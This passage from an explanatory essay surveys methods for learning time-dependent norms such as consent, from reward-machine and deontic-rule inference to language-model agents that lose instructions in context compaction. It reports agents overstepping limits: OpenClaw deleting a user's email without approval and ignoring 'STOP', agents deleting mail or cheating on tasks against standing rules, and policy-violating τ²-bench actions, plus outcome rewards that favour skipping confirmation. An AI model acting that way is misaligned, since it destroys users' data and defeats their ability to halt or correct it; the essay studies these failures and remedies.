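### What the reward-machine experiments covered

In the first experiment, an agent patrols four rooms in a fixed order on a four-by-four grid, and its moves occasionally slip. Histories of up to six steps were enough, although the theorem guarantees success only at 256. The solver found six machines that differed only in their node names. The method also worked on a three-by-three grid with a hallway between the rooms, where it needed histories of up to nine steps, and on a 60-state task of stacking three blocks in a given order.

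A final experiment added a forbidden arrangement of the blocks. If the demonstrator completes the stack without passing through this arrangement, it earns a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through the arrangement, it earns nothing more. In both cases its later actions don't affect its reward, so it acts at random. Its later behaviour therefore looks the same after success and failure, and more than 1,000 machines fitted the data when the learner could use four nodes. With three nodes, the learner found a single machine, apart from renaming the nodes. Someone who reads a learned machine to find out what counts as a breach could be badly misled, because the learner can fit the data without distinguishing between completing the task properly and breaking the rule.

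Most of the experiments also assumed that if an event moves the machine into a node, the same event can't immediately move it out again. This greatly reduces the number of histories to compare, and it is reasonable for patrolling rooms. But it excludes countdowns, where each minute in which nothing happens has to move the machine to the next node. A learner with this assumption could represent "no washing until she agrees", but not "call within ten minutes". The assumption can be dropped, but learning then takes more computation.

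A more serious difficulty is that the theory requires a demonstrator that sometimes makes mistakes. The demonstrator follows a maximum-entropy policy, which gives every action some probability, so every possible history eventually occurs. If the demonstrator in the consent example never made a mistake, its next action in a silent state would always match its last one. No two histories ending in the same state would then lead to different actions, and the algorithm would stop at one node. Rewards in this framework depend on the node and the next label, so a machine with one node is just a state-only reward, the kind that failed in 2018.

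Suppose instead that the right action earns 5 more than the wrong one. With the weight that Shehab and colleagues put on randomness, the demonstrator slips on 0.7 percent of steps. The 30 runs of 30 steps in the 2018 experiment would then contain about five silent steps right after a slip. These steps are the only evidence that the demonstrator remembers what the person wanted rather than repeating its last action. The same shortage of evidence affects the duty to report mistakes.

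The published version of *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* adds experiments with a robotic arm and with real data from mice. According to the group's later work, it also deals with the errors that arise when a learner estimates the policy from a limited number of records.

### Doing without labels

In the 2025 work, someone has to label the states. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes this requirement. Its learner receives only raw states and the demonstrator's action probabilities after each sequence of states. It searches for a labelling and a machine at the same time, and the same limit of $|S|u^2$ steps is enough.

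The experiments tested the method on four-by-four grids. In a warehouse task, a robot repeatedly picks something up at one corner and drops it off at another while avoiding a danger zone. The learner gave separate labels to the pickup point, the drop-off point and the danger zone, and one shared label to all other cells, without being told that any of these places mattered. In the patrol task, the learner identified which cells formed each room, even when the rooms had irregular shapes.

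Both tasks needed histories of up to nine steps, which add up to a lot of data even on a grid of 16 cells. The patrol task produced 382,000 histories and 414 million pairs of histories that had to end in different nodes. Storing the pairs took almost 25 gigabytes, and the experiment used only a random sample of them.

To reduce this, the learner can choose which histories to query. It keeps a set of machines that fit the data so far and looks for a pair of histories for which half the machines predict the same final node. If the demonstrator acts differently after the two histories, the learner can discard that half. Starting from histories of six steps and querying up to 250 pairs at each longer length, the best version found the right answer in about 97 percent of trials by length 13. It needed less than one percent of the memory for storing pairs and half the time.

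A care worker could answer questions like these about situations that careful work never produces, for example, "She refused, you carried on by mistake, and now she is quiet. What do you do next?" But going from length 6 to length 13 takes up to 1,750 pairs of questions, even for a task with 16 cells and four rooms. The algorithm also needs to know how likely the worker is to take each action, which people may not be able to report accurately.

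Kasenberg and colleagues called in 2018 for a mechanism that changes the state space during learning, and this work largely provides one. Designers using Shehab and colleagues' method don't have to know what to store, because they supply only an upper limit on the number of nodes. The learner finds memory and rewards in separate steps, first building the machine and then running IRL on the result. The 2026 paper covers only the machine and the labels, and leaves the rewards to the earlier method.

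Once the learner can build its own memory, the remaining objection to IRL is about evidence and scale. The guarantees assume a small, known world and a nearly complete description of what the demonstrator would do in it. They also assume that the raw state includes the relevant events. If the robot's sensors don't register the word "stop", the learner can't recover it by grouping the states differently.

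### Reading obligations off behaviour

In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little take a much simpler approach. If everyone the learner has watched takes the same action in a given state, the learner treats that action as obligatory there. If it has seen more than one action in that state, it treats them all as permitted, and it treats every action it hasn't seen as forbidden. The agent then uses reinforcement learning to choose among the permitted actions.

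They tested this in a simulated supermarket where shoppers fetch baskets, collect food and pay. The simulator detects twelve kinds of violation, including stealing carts, bumping into people and leaving with unpaid food. For fetching a basket, the state was the shopper's position on a 19-by-23 grid. After 1,000 demonstrations, the learner had found an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 positions where it had a decision to make. It could then complete the task almost every time from the start of training, while an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 episodes to do well.

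This comparison favours the new method because its demonstrations came from an agent that had already trained for 2,500 episodes with a penalty of 50 for each violation, while the ordinary learner had no demonstrations. Comparing the new method with plain imitation would be better, and Scheutz and Little plan to do this in future work.

They also tried maximum-entropy IRL, which took about 50 hours but recovered a reward similar to the one used to train the demonstrator. The task doesn't test the argument about history, because fetching a basket requires no memory of earlier events.

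Most of the 278 "obligations" are probably not norms either. A trained agent tends to take the same action each time it reaches a particular square, so the rule classifies that action as obligatory. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an apparently obligatory action may just be the best one available. Under the same rule, a robot that watched a left-handed nurse would treat holding the cloth in its left hand as an obligation.

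### Applying the rule to consent

If the state leaves out the refusal, the rule gives a dangerous result in the two rooms. The demonstrations include one worker washing and the other holding off in the same state, so the learner treats both actions as permitted, even though the second worker held off because the patient had refused. Reinforcement learning then favors whichever action brings more reward, so if finishing a wash is rewarded, the robot washes patients who have refused.

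Scheutz and Little say that their agent never violates a norm, since it takes only actions it has seen a norm-abiding agent take in the same state. This holds only if the state contains everything the norm depends on. If the state included a bit recording refusal, the agent would learn from one example of each case that washing is obligatory in one room and forbidden in the other.

Like plain imitation, it would have succeeded in the 2018 consent experiment, provided the demonstrator always waited for consent before starting. If the demonstrator gave care even once before the first signal, which the formula allowed, both actions would become permitted in the silent state where the robot has not just given care.

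The rule is just as sensitive to mistakes, so more data makes the learner more permissive. If workers do the wrong thing 1 percent of the time, an obligation has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 observations of the same state, because it survives only if the workers did the same thing every time. After 1,000 observations, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

A learner that reasons with probabilities can avoid this. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (2024), Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan have agents assume that most others follow a shared set of norms while pursuing their own aims. The agents then infer obligations and prohibitions from others' behavior, including violations.

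The same kind of reasoning could apply to refusals. Suppose workers comply 95 percent of the time if washing after a refusal is forbidden, and wash half the time if it is not. The learner starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the norm exists, then observes workers hold off 19 times and wash once. These observations are about 20,000 times more likely if the norm exists, which raises its probability to 95 percent. Scheutz and Little's rule would classify washing as permitted from the same 20 observations. The probabilistic learner still needs a state that records the refusal and a candidate rule that mentions it.

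Scheutz and Little's second algorithm looks for more general obligations. It finds the places that all the demonstrations visit and checks which propositions change between them. From two shopping trips with different lists, it inferred that a shopper must at some point have a basket, have something in it, have paid, and be at the exit. These obligations don't require paying before leaving, although Scheutz and Little explain that the learner could keep the order by nesting them.

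None of these obligations depends on an event such as a refusal. If the algorithm were given demonstrations of two washes that both ended with a clean patient, it would infer that the patient must be clean at some point, with no exception for a patient who says "stop".

They also point out that the method assumes actions always succeed. If a mistake puts a robot in a state that no demonstrator visited, the method treats that state as forbidden and gives the robot no guidance on what to do next. A robot that has just given someone the wrong tablets would be in such a state.

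### How the methods compare

| | Norm inference | Reward-machine inference | Scheutz and Little's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the learner starts with | how actions change the world, and a list of propositions | how actions change the world, a limit on nodes and, in the 2025 version, labels | recorded states and actions, in a world where actions always succeed |
| Where the memory comes from | the automaton for each formula | differences in behaviour after different histories | only what is already in the state |
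| What a person can read | a formula | a diagram with unnamed nodes, and a set of rewards | lists of obligatory and permitted actions |
| Demonstrations in the tests | three records of ten steps | action probabilities for every history of up to 6 to 9 steps | 1,000 trajectories for single actions, two for general obligations |
| Largest grid or other discrete world | 77 states | 60 states | 437 positions |
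| Main weakness | the number of formulas grows exponentially with length | the number of histories grows exponentially with length | a single exception turns an obligation into a permission |

Norm inference produces the most readable result, as long as the formula is short. A nurse could check "no care until the person consents" with a little help, but most people would find 15 symbols of nested "until" hard to read. A reward machine shows what the robot remembers, but somebody has to work out what each node means and, in the 2026 version, what each label means. Scheutz and Little's lists are easy to read one entry at a time, but they don't include the reasons behind the entries.

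None of these experiments involved a patient or a care worker. The demonstrators were either mice or, in the grid, block, vacuuming and supermarket tests, programs that the researchers had built or trained. With the programs, the researchers knew the right answer in advance, which is useful for checking an algorithm. But a real ward would have many demonstrators who disagree, make mistakes and know things the sensors don't record.

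### Leaving the memory to a recurrent network

One could also skip formulas and machines and train a recurrent neural network. Such a network can certainly store consent. A single unit is enough:

$$h_t=\tanh(2h_{t-1}+6x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 when the person consents, −1 when they withdraw consent and 0 when they are silent. After consent, $h$ settles at about 0.96 and stays there through any length of silence. After a withdrawal, it settles at about −0.96. The robot gives care when $h$ is positive.

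Training might not find this solution, though. If the network learns a weight of 0.9 instead of 2, its memory fades. Twenty silent steps after a refusal, $h$ is at most 12 percent of its original size, and after a hundred it is almost zero. Any noise in the network could then outweigh the refusal. With the signal rates from 2018, only about one silence in a hundred lasts for twenty steps, so the training data would contain little evidence against the fading version.

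There is some evidence that explicit memory can work better than recurrent networks. In *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2019) had agents learn a reward machine and a policy together in three environments where they could see only part of the situation. These agents clearly outperformed several that used recurrent networks as memory. But they learned from rewards and their own experience, not from demonstrations, and the networks date from 2019, so the result doesn't show that a recurrent network couldn't learn to respect consent.

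Kasenberg and colleagues' worry about interpretability is more durable. Anyone can confirm that a two-node automaton stores a refusal indefinitely by checking that silence never changes its current node. With a large network, an engineer can simulate a refusal followed by 1,000 silent steps and see what the robot does, but each simulation tests only one history.

A recurrent network also can't make up for evidence missing from the demonstrations. If the demonstrator in the 2018 consent example never makes a mistake, the network can fit every silent step after the first signal by copying the robot's last action, without learning to store the person's wishes.

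## Language-model agents instructed to ask before acting

In a language-model agent, a large language model receives the text of the conversation so far and writes either a message to the user or a *tool call*, a line of text that makes other software do something, such as delete an email. The agent can therefore reread the past, whereas a recurrent network has to compress it into a fixed set of numbers. Users often give these agents a norm that extends over time, like "ask me before you delete anything". The agents don't normally run an IRL algorithm, so the 2017 argument can apply only to the record they act on and to the rewards developers use to train them.

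### The conversation as the state

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, describe the model's reply as a function of the whole conversation history and the newest message. Let $h_t$ be everything the agent has read and written up to step $t$, $a_t$ its next action, and $o_{t+1}$ whatever comes back from the user or the software. Then

$$h_{t+1}=(h_t,a_t,o_{t+1})$$

If we treat the history $h_t$ as the state, the next state contains the entire past, so the reward $R(h_t,a_t,h_{t+1})=f(h_{t+1})$ is Markov for any function $f$ that scores histories. To score only complete conversations, a designer can set $f$ to zero until the last step and then correct for discounting.

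The 2017 objection in its original form therefore no longer applies, as long as the record is intact. Only one transcript contains the word "stop", so the two rooms with half-washed patients are now different states. Norms about fair lots or the patient's power to stop the robot remain difficult because they depend on more than what happened.

A drawback of treating the whole transcript as the state, as Kasenberg and colleagues pointed out, is that no state ever recurs. If a conversation has 50 sentences and each could be worded in two equivalent ways, there are $2^{50}$ transcripts, about a quadrillion, that mean the same thing and call for the same action. An agent will have trained on almost none of them. Whether it treats "let's leave that for now" as a refusal depends on how the network generalises from other conversations, and the theorem about optimal policies doesn't help with that.

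Current models generalise quite well for simple rules. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents a standing rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then ordinary work, then a request that required breaking the rule. None of the seven models broke the rule while it was still in the conversation.

### When a summary replaces the record

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation approaches the limit, the software running the agent usually has a model summarise it, and the agent continues from the summary without the original. Developers call this *compaction*. *Slipstream* (2026) describes it as a routine part of long tasks and reports that Anthropic recommends it for some workloads after only 5,000 to 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

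Let $C(h)$ be the summary that compaction produces from a history $h$. Suppose $h$ contains a refusal and $h'$ doesn't, but $C(h)=C(h')$. The agent then faces the same problem as in the two-rooms example. If the norms require different actions after $h$ and $h'$, no reward defined on the summaries can be sufficient to represent them. Arnold and colleagues proposed grouping histories that are morally alike. Compaction also groups histories, but it tends to merge those that leave the task at the same point, even if they differ morally.

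This may be what happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. She asked OpenClaw, an agent that can manage a person's email and calendar, to suggest what to delete from her inbox but to do nothing until she told it to. According to her posts (reproduced in Willison, 2026), this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction". It then began deleting her email. Fortune also covered the incident in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026).

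Her diagnosis is plausible, but it doesn't fit every detail. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes a later exchange in which Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, and it replied that it did and had violated it. This is weak evidence that the instruction had survived, because her question repeated it. It is harder to explain why the agent carried on deleting after she sent "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", until she ran to her computer and killed the processes. An earlier compaction can't have removed orders she had only just sent. The agent may not have read them in time, which would mean that her messages couldn't interrupt it, not that it had forgotten them. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* also quotes Yue as saying that she had deleted the "be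 proactive" instructions she could find beforehand, might have missed something, and hadn't yet worked that part out.

Wang and colleagues based an experiment on the incident. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and reviewed a mailbox under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". After 100,000 tokens the software compacted the conversation, and a scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

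| What the summary did with the instruction | Sessions | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
|---|---|---|
| kept it | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| dropped it | 75 | 28 (37%) |

The comparison with the period before compaction isn't quite fair, because the message to continue came only after compaction. A better test used the same summaries and mailboxes but restated the rule in the first message after compaction, which reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13. Thirteen is still a lot when the agent has just reread the rule, possibly because a summary can change the task as well as omit the rule. In the session that Wang and colleagues print, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails.

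Chen's results support the same conclusion. After compaction, the seven models broke the rule in 30 percent of cases. A follow-up analysis of five of the models pooled several kinds of compaction. Those models broke the rule 38 percent of the time when the summary had dropped it, and never when the summary had kept it.

### Which instructions disappear

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested stronger models on much longer jobs. In one, an agent has to rebuild a piece of software under three rules: it must not copy the original, it must not use the internet, and it must write its own implementation. The rules appear once, in the first message. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, although the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.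 GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 and never lost all three.

They also examined 44 real sessions of people working with a coding agent and extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction. The next summary kept 81 percent of them, but the ones it lost make that figure less reassuring.

| Kind of instruction | Share lost in the next summary |
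|---|---|
| what to build | 6.2% |
| how to work | 35.9% |
| what not to do or touch | 36.8% |

A refusal belongs in the last row. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps the information needed to continue the task, and a prohibition isn't needed for that. An agent can also recover a lost product requirement from its own files, but a patient's "no" may exist only in the conversation.

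The loss also accumulates, because each new summary is based on the previous one and nothing restores a lost rule. If each summary had a 36.8 percent chance of losing a given prohibition, about 10 percent of prohibitions would survive five summaries. The two-condition automaton for consent would keep all of them.

Lost rules don't explain every violation. Agents that cheated on the software task began before the first compaction, when all three rules were still in their context. Salle and colleagues point out that violations could also cause rules to be lost, since a model that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to repeat it in a summary.

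The obvious repair is to store instructions separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues have a model extract the user's constraints and append them after each compaction. The compactors they tested kept only 17 percent of the constraints on average, but the separate list kept over 90 percent, and agents then complied in 93.4 to 96.3 percent of tests. The list serves the same purpose as the consent bit and must also be kept up to date. If a patient refuses a wash and later agrees to it, the robot will go on obeying the refusal unless the list records the change.

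### A benchmark that requires confirmation

An agent with a complete record can still learn to ignore the duty to ask if it is scored only on results. The best-known benchmark with such a duty is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates customer service. A language model plays a customer with private instructions, for example to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed. The agent has a written policy, tools for reading and changing a database, and at most 30 actions. The benchmark has 115 tasks in a shop and 50 at an airline. Under the shop's policy, the agent needs the customer's confirmation before it processes a return.

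The score for each conversation is

$$r=r_{\text{action}}\times r_{\text{output}}$$

The score is the product of two factors. The first is 1 if the final database exactly matches the only correct outcome, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contained all the information the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. An agent that breaks the policy by cancelling the wrong order fails. But an agent that returns the right bottle without asking passes, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, because the score doesn't depend on the sequence of events.

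The τ-bench paper also reports results with the policy removed from the agent's instructions. The score of GPT-4o, the best model at the time, fell from 33.2 to 10.8 percent on the airline tasks but only from 61.2 to 56.8 percent on the shop tasks. On the shop tasks, then, an agent that had never been told to ask for confirmation did almost as well as one that had. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends τ-bench partly because researchers can use it to measure how well agents follow rules, but the score it describes is the same comparison of databases, which on its own can't show whether an agent asks for confirmation.

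The benchmark's more useful contribution is a measure of reliability, pass^$k$, which is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of $k$ attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds $c$ times in $n$ trials, the estimate for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

and the benchmark averages this over tasks. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61 percent of single attempts in the shop, but its pass^8 was below 25 percent. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been only about 2 percent, so the model must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

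Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, released two expanded versions, τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026. In τ²-bench, the customer can also use tools. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that success in τ²-bench depends on the final database and on natural-language assertions. These assertions could catch a missing confirmation if someone writes one that checks for it. τ³-bench adds spoken conversations and large collections of company documents.

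Sierra reports that text models succeed on at most about 85 percent of single attempts at the older kind of task. *τ-Voice* gives the same figure for GPT-5 on 278 tasks, compared with 31 to 51 percent for voice agents with clean audio, a difference that matters for a robot that has to speak with patients. In the new banking tasks, the agent must find the relevant policy among roughly 700 documents. Sierra's results imply that the best agent succeeds on about 37 percent of these tasks, in a comparison that included Claude Opus 4.7.

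An average success rate of 85 percent doesn't determine how reliably an agent repeats its successes. Because the average of $p^8$ can't be lower than the eighth power of the average of $p$, pass^8 must be at least 27 percent, but it could be as high as 85 percent if the agent always solves the same tasks. This matters for consent because a robot that washes a patient twice a day and fails independently on 15 percent of occasions would handle consent wrongly about twice a week.

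### What a question costs

If developers train an agent on outcomes alone, asking can lower its reward. Suppose the agent gets 1 for doing what the user wants, including holding off when the user would refuse, and 0 otherwise. Asking a question subtracts 0.05 because it takes time, and 3 percent of users would refuse. An agent that always asks gets every outcome right and receives $1-0.05=0.95$. An agent that acts without asking is right 97 percent of the time and averages 0.97. The agent therefore gets more reward on average by skipping the question, even though it has access to the entire conversation, much as a care robot could gain by never asking about washing.

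The designer could add a penalty $L$ for acting when the user would have refused. If $p$ is the share of users who would refuse and $c$ the cost of a question, asking is better when

$$1-c>(1-p)-pL,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad L>\frac{c}{p}-1$$

The designer could instead penalise every action taken without asking by an amount $q$, whatever the user would have said. Asking is then better when $q>c-p$.

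| Share who would refuse, $p$ | Penalty needed for acting against the user's wishes, $L$ | Penalty needed for acting without asking, $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 4 | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 49 | 0.049 |

A penalty for acting when the user would have refused has to be larger when refusals are rarer, and applying it requires information about what users who were never asked would have said. A penalty for acting without asking never has to exceed the reward lost by asking a question, so a designer can set it without knowing how often people refuse. But it requires a grader that evaluates the sequence of events, and it should cover only actions that need consent.

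The design of τ-bench makes asking even less rewarding. The customer's private instructions allow only one correct outcome, so confirming a request improves the agent's score only if it exposes a misunderstanding. Researchers already use reinforcement learning to train agents that converse with users, as in *MUA-RL* (2025), which also notes that τ-bench requires confirmation for returns and exchanges. The arithmetic shows only the direction in which an outcome reward would push such an agent, and experiments would be needed to measure how far training moves it.

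### Checking the order of events

A grader that reads the whole log can test the norm directly. For this it helps to have an operator that looks backwards. In temporal logic, $p\,S\,q$ ("$p$ since $q$") is true now if $q$ held at some point up to now and $p$ has held ever since. The rule about confirmation is then

$$G\big(\textit{delete}\rightarrow(\neg\textit{withdrawn}\;S\;\textit{confirmed})\big)$$

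The agent may delete something only if the user has already confirmed the deletion and has not withdrawn that confirmation. Software can check this at each deletion without waiting to see what happens later.

*Governance at the Boundary* (2026) describes a benchmark that scores agents in roughly this way. Its ten rules include a type called "require before", and the checker replays each run in a fresh copy of the environment so that it can evaluate every tool call against the facts at the time of the call. The timing matters because if an agent deletes a file at noon and the user approves at one o'clock, the final state looks the same as if the agent had asked first.

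Other software intervenes before a violation occurs. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents AGENT-C, which enforces formal temporal rules on an agent's tool calls as the agent works. The rules can refer to the results of earlier tool calls, but not future ones. An engineer could add confirmation by making "ask the user" a tool that returns the user's answer. The checker would then enforce the confirmation rule even if compaction erased it from the agent's context, provided the checker kept its own log.

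Blocking works well for "ask before acting" because there is a particular action to block. It works less well for the duty to report a mistake, since an agent that stays silent never makes a forbidden call. The software would have to block some other action, such as closing the session, until the agent had reported the mistake.

*The Agent Knew* (2026) compared each of 894 database changes in published τ²-bench airline runs with the written policy and found that 227 of them, about one in four, were forbidden. The runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini, so the results are weak evidence about the newest models. The count includes violations of any part of the policy, not just the confirmation rules. The conversations are fairly short, so lost records probably don't explain the violations. In a further test with three open models, the agents broke the policy when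 they hadn't checked whether an action was allowed, not after learning that it was forbidden. An agent can obey a plain "don't act until I tell you to" and still overlook a rule about baggage or refunds that it has to look up and apply to the case.

Someone still has to decide which words count as a confirmation. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) covers 1,980 older τ-bench runs, and the errors it reports in its first set of labels show how easily this goes wrong. One rule depended on whether the customer had named the booking. In the first labels, a booking counted as named only if the customer gave the exact six-character reservation code, although customers usually just describe the trip. A flight from JFK counted as unnamed if the customer had said "New York". The temporal part of the rule was simple, and the mistakes came from the propositions. A ward could avoid the problem by having patients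 press a button marked "yes", which would give the checker an unambiguous event, but patients could not use it to set conditions such as "only if the water is warm".
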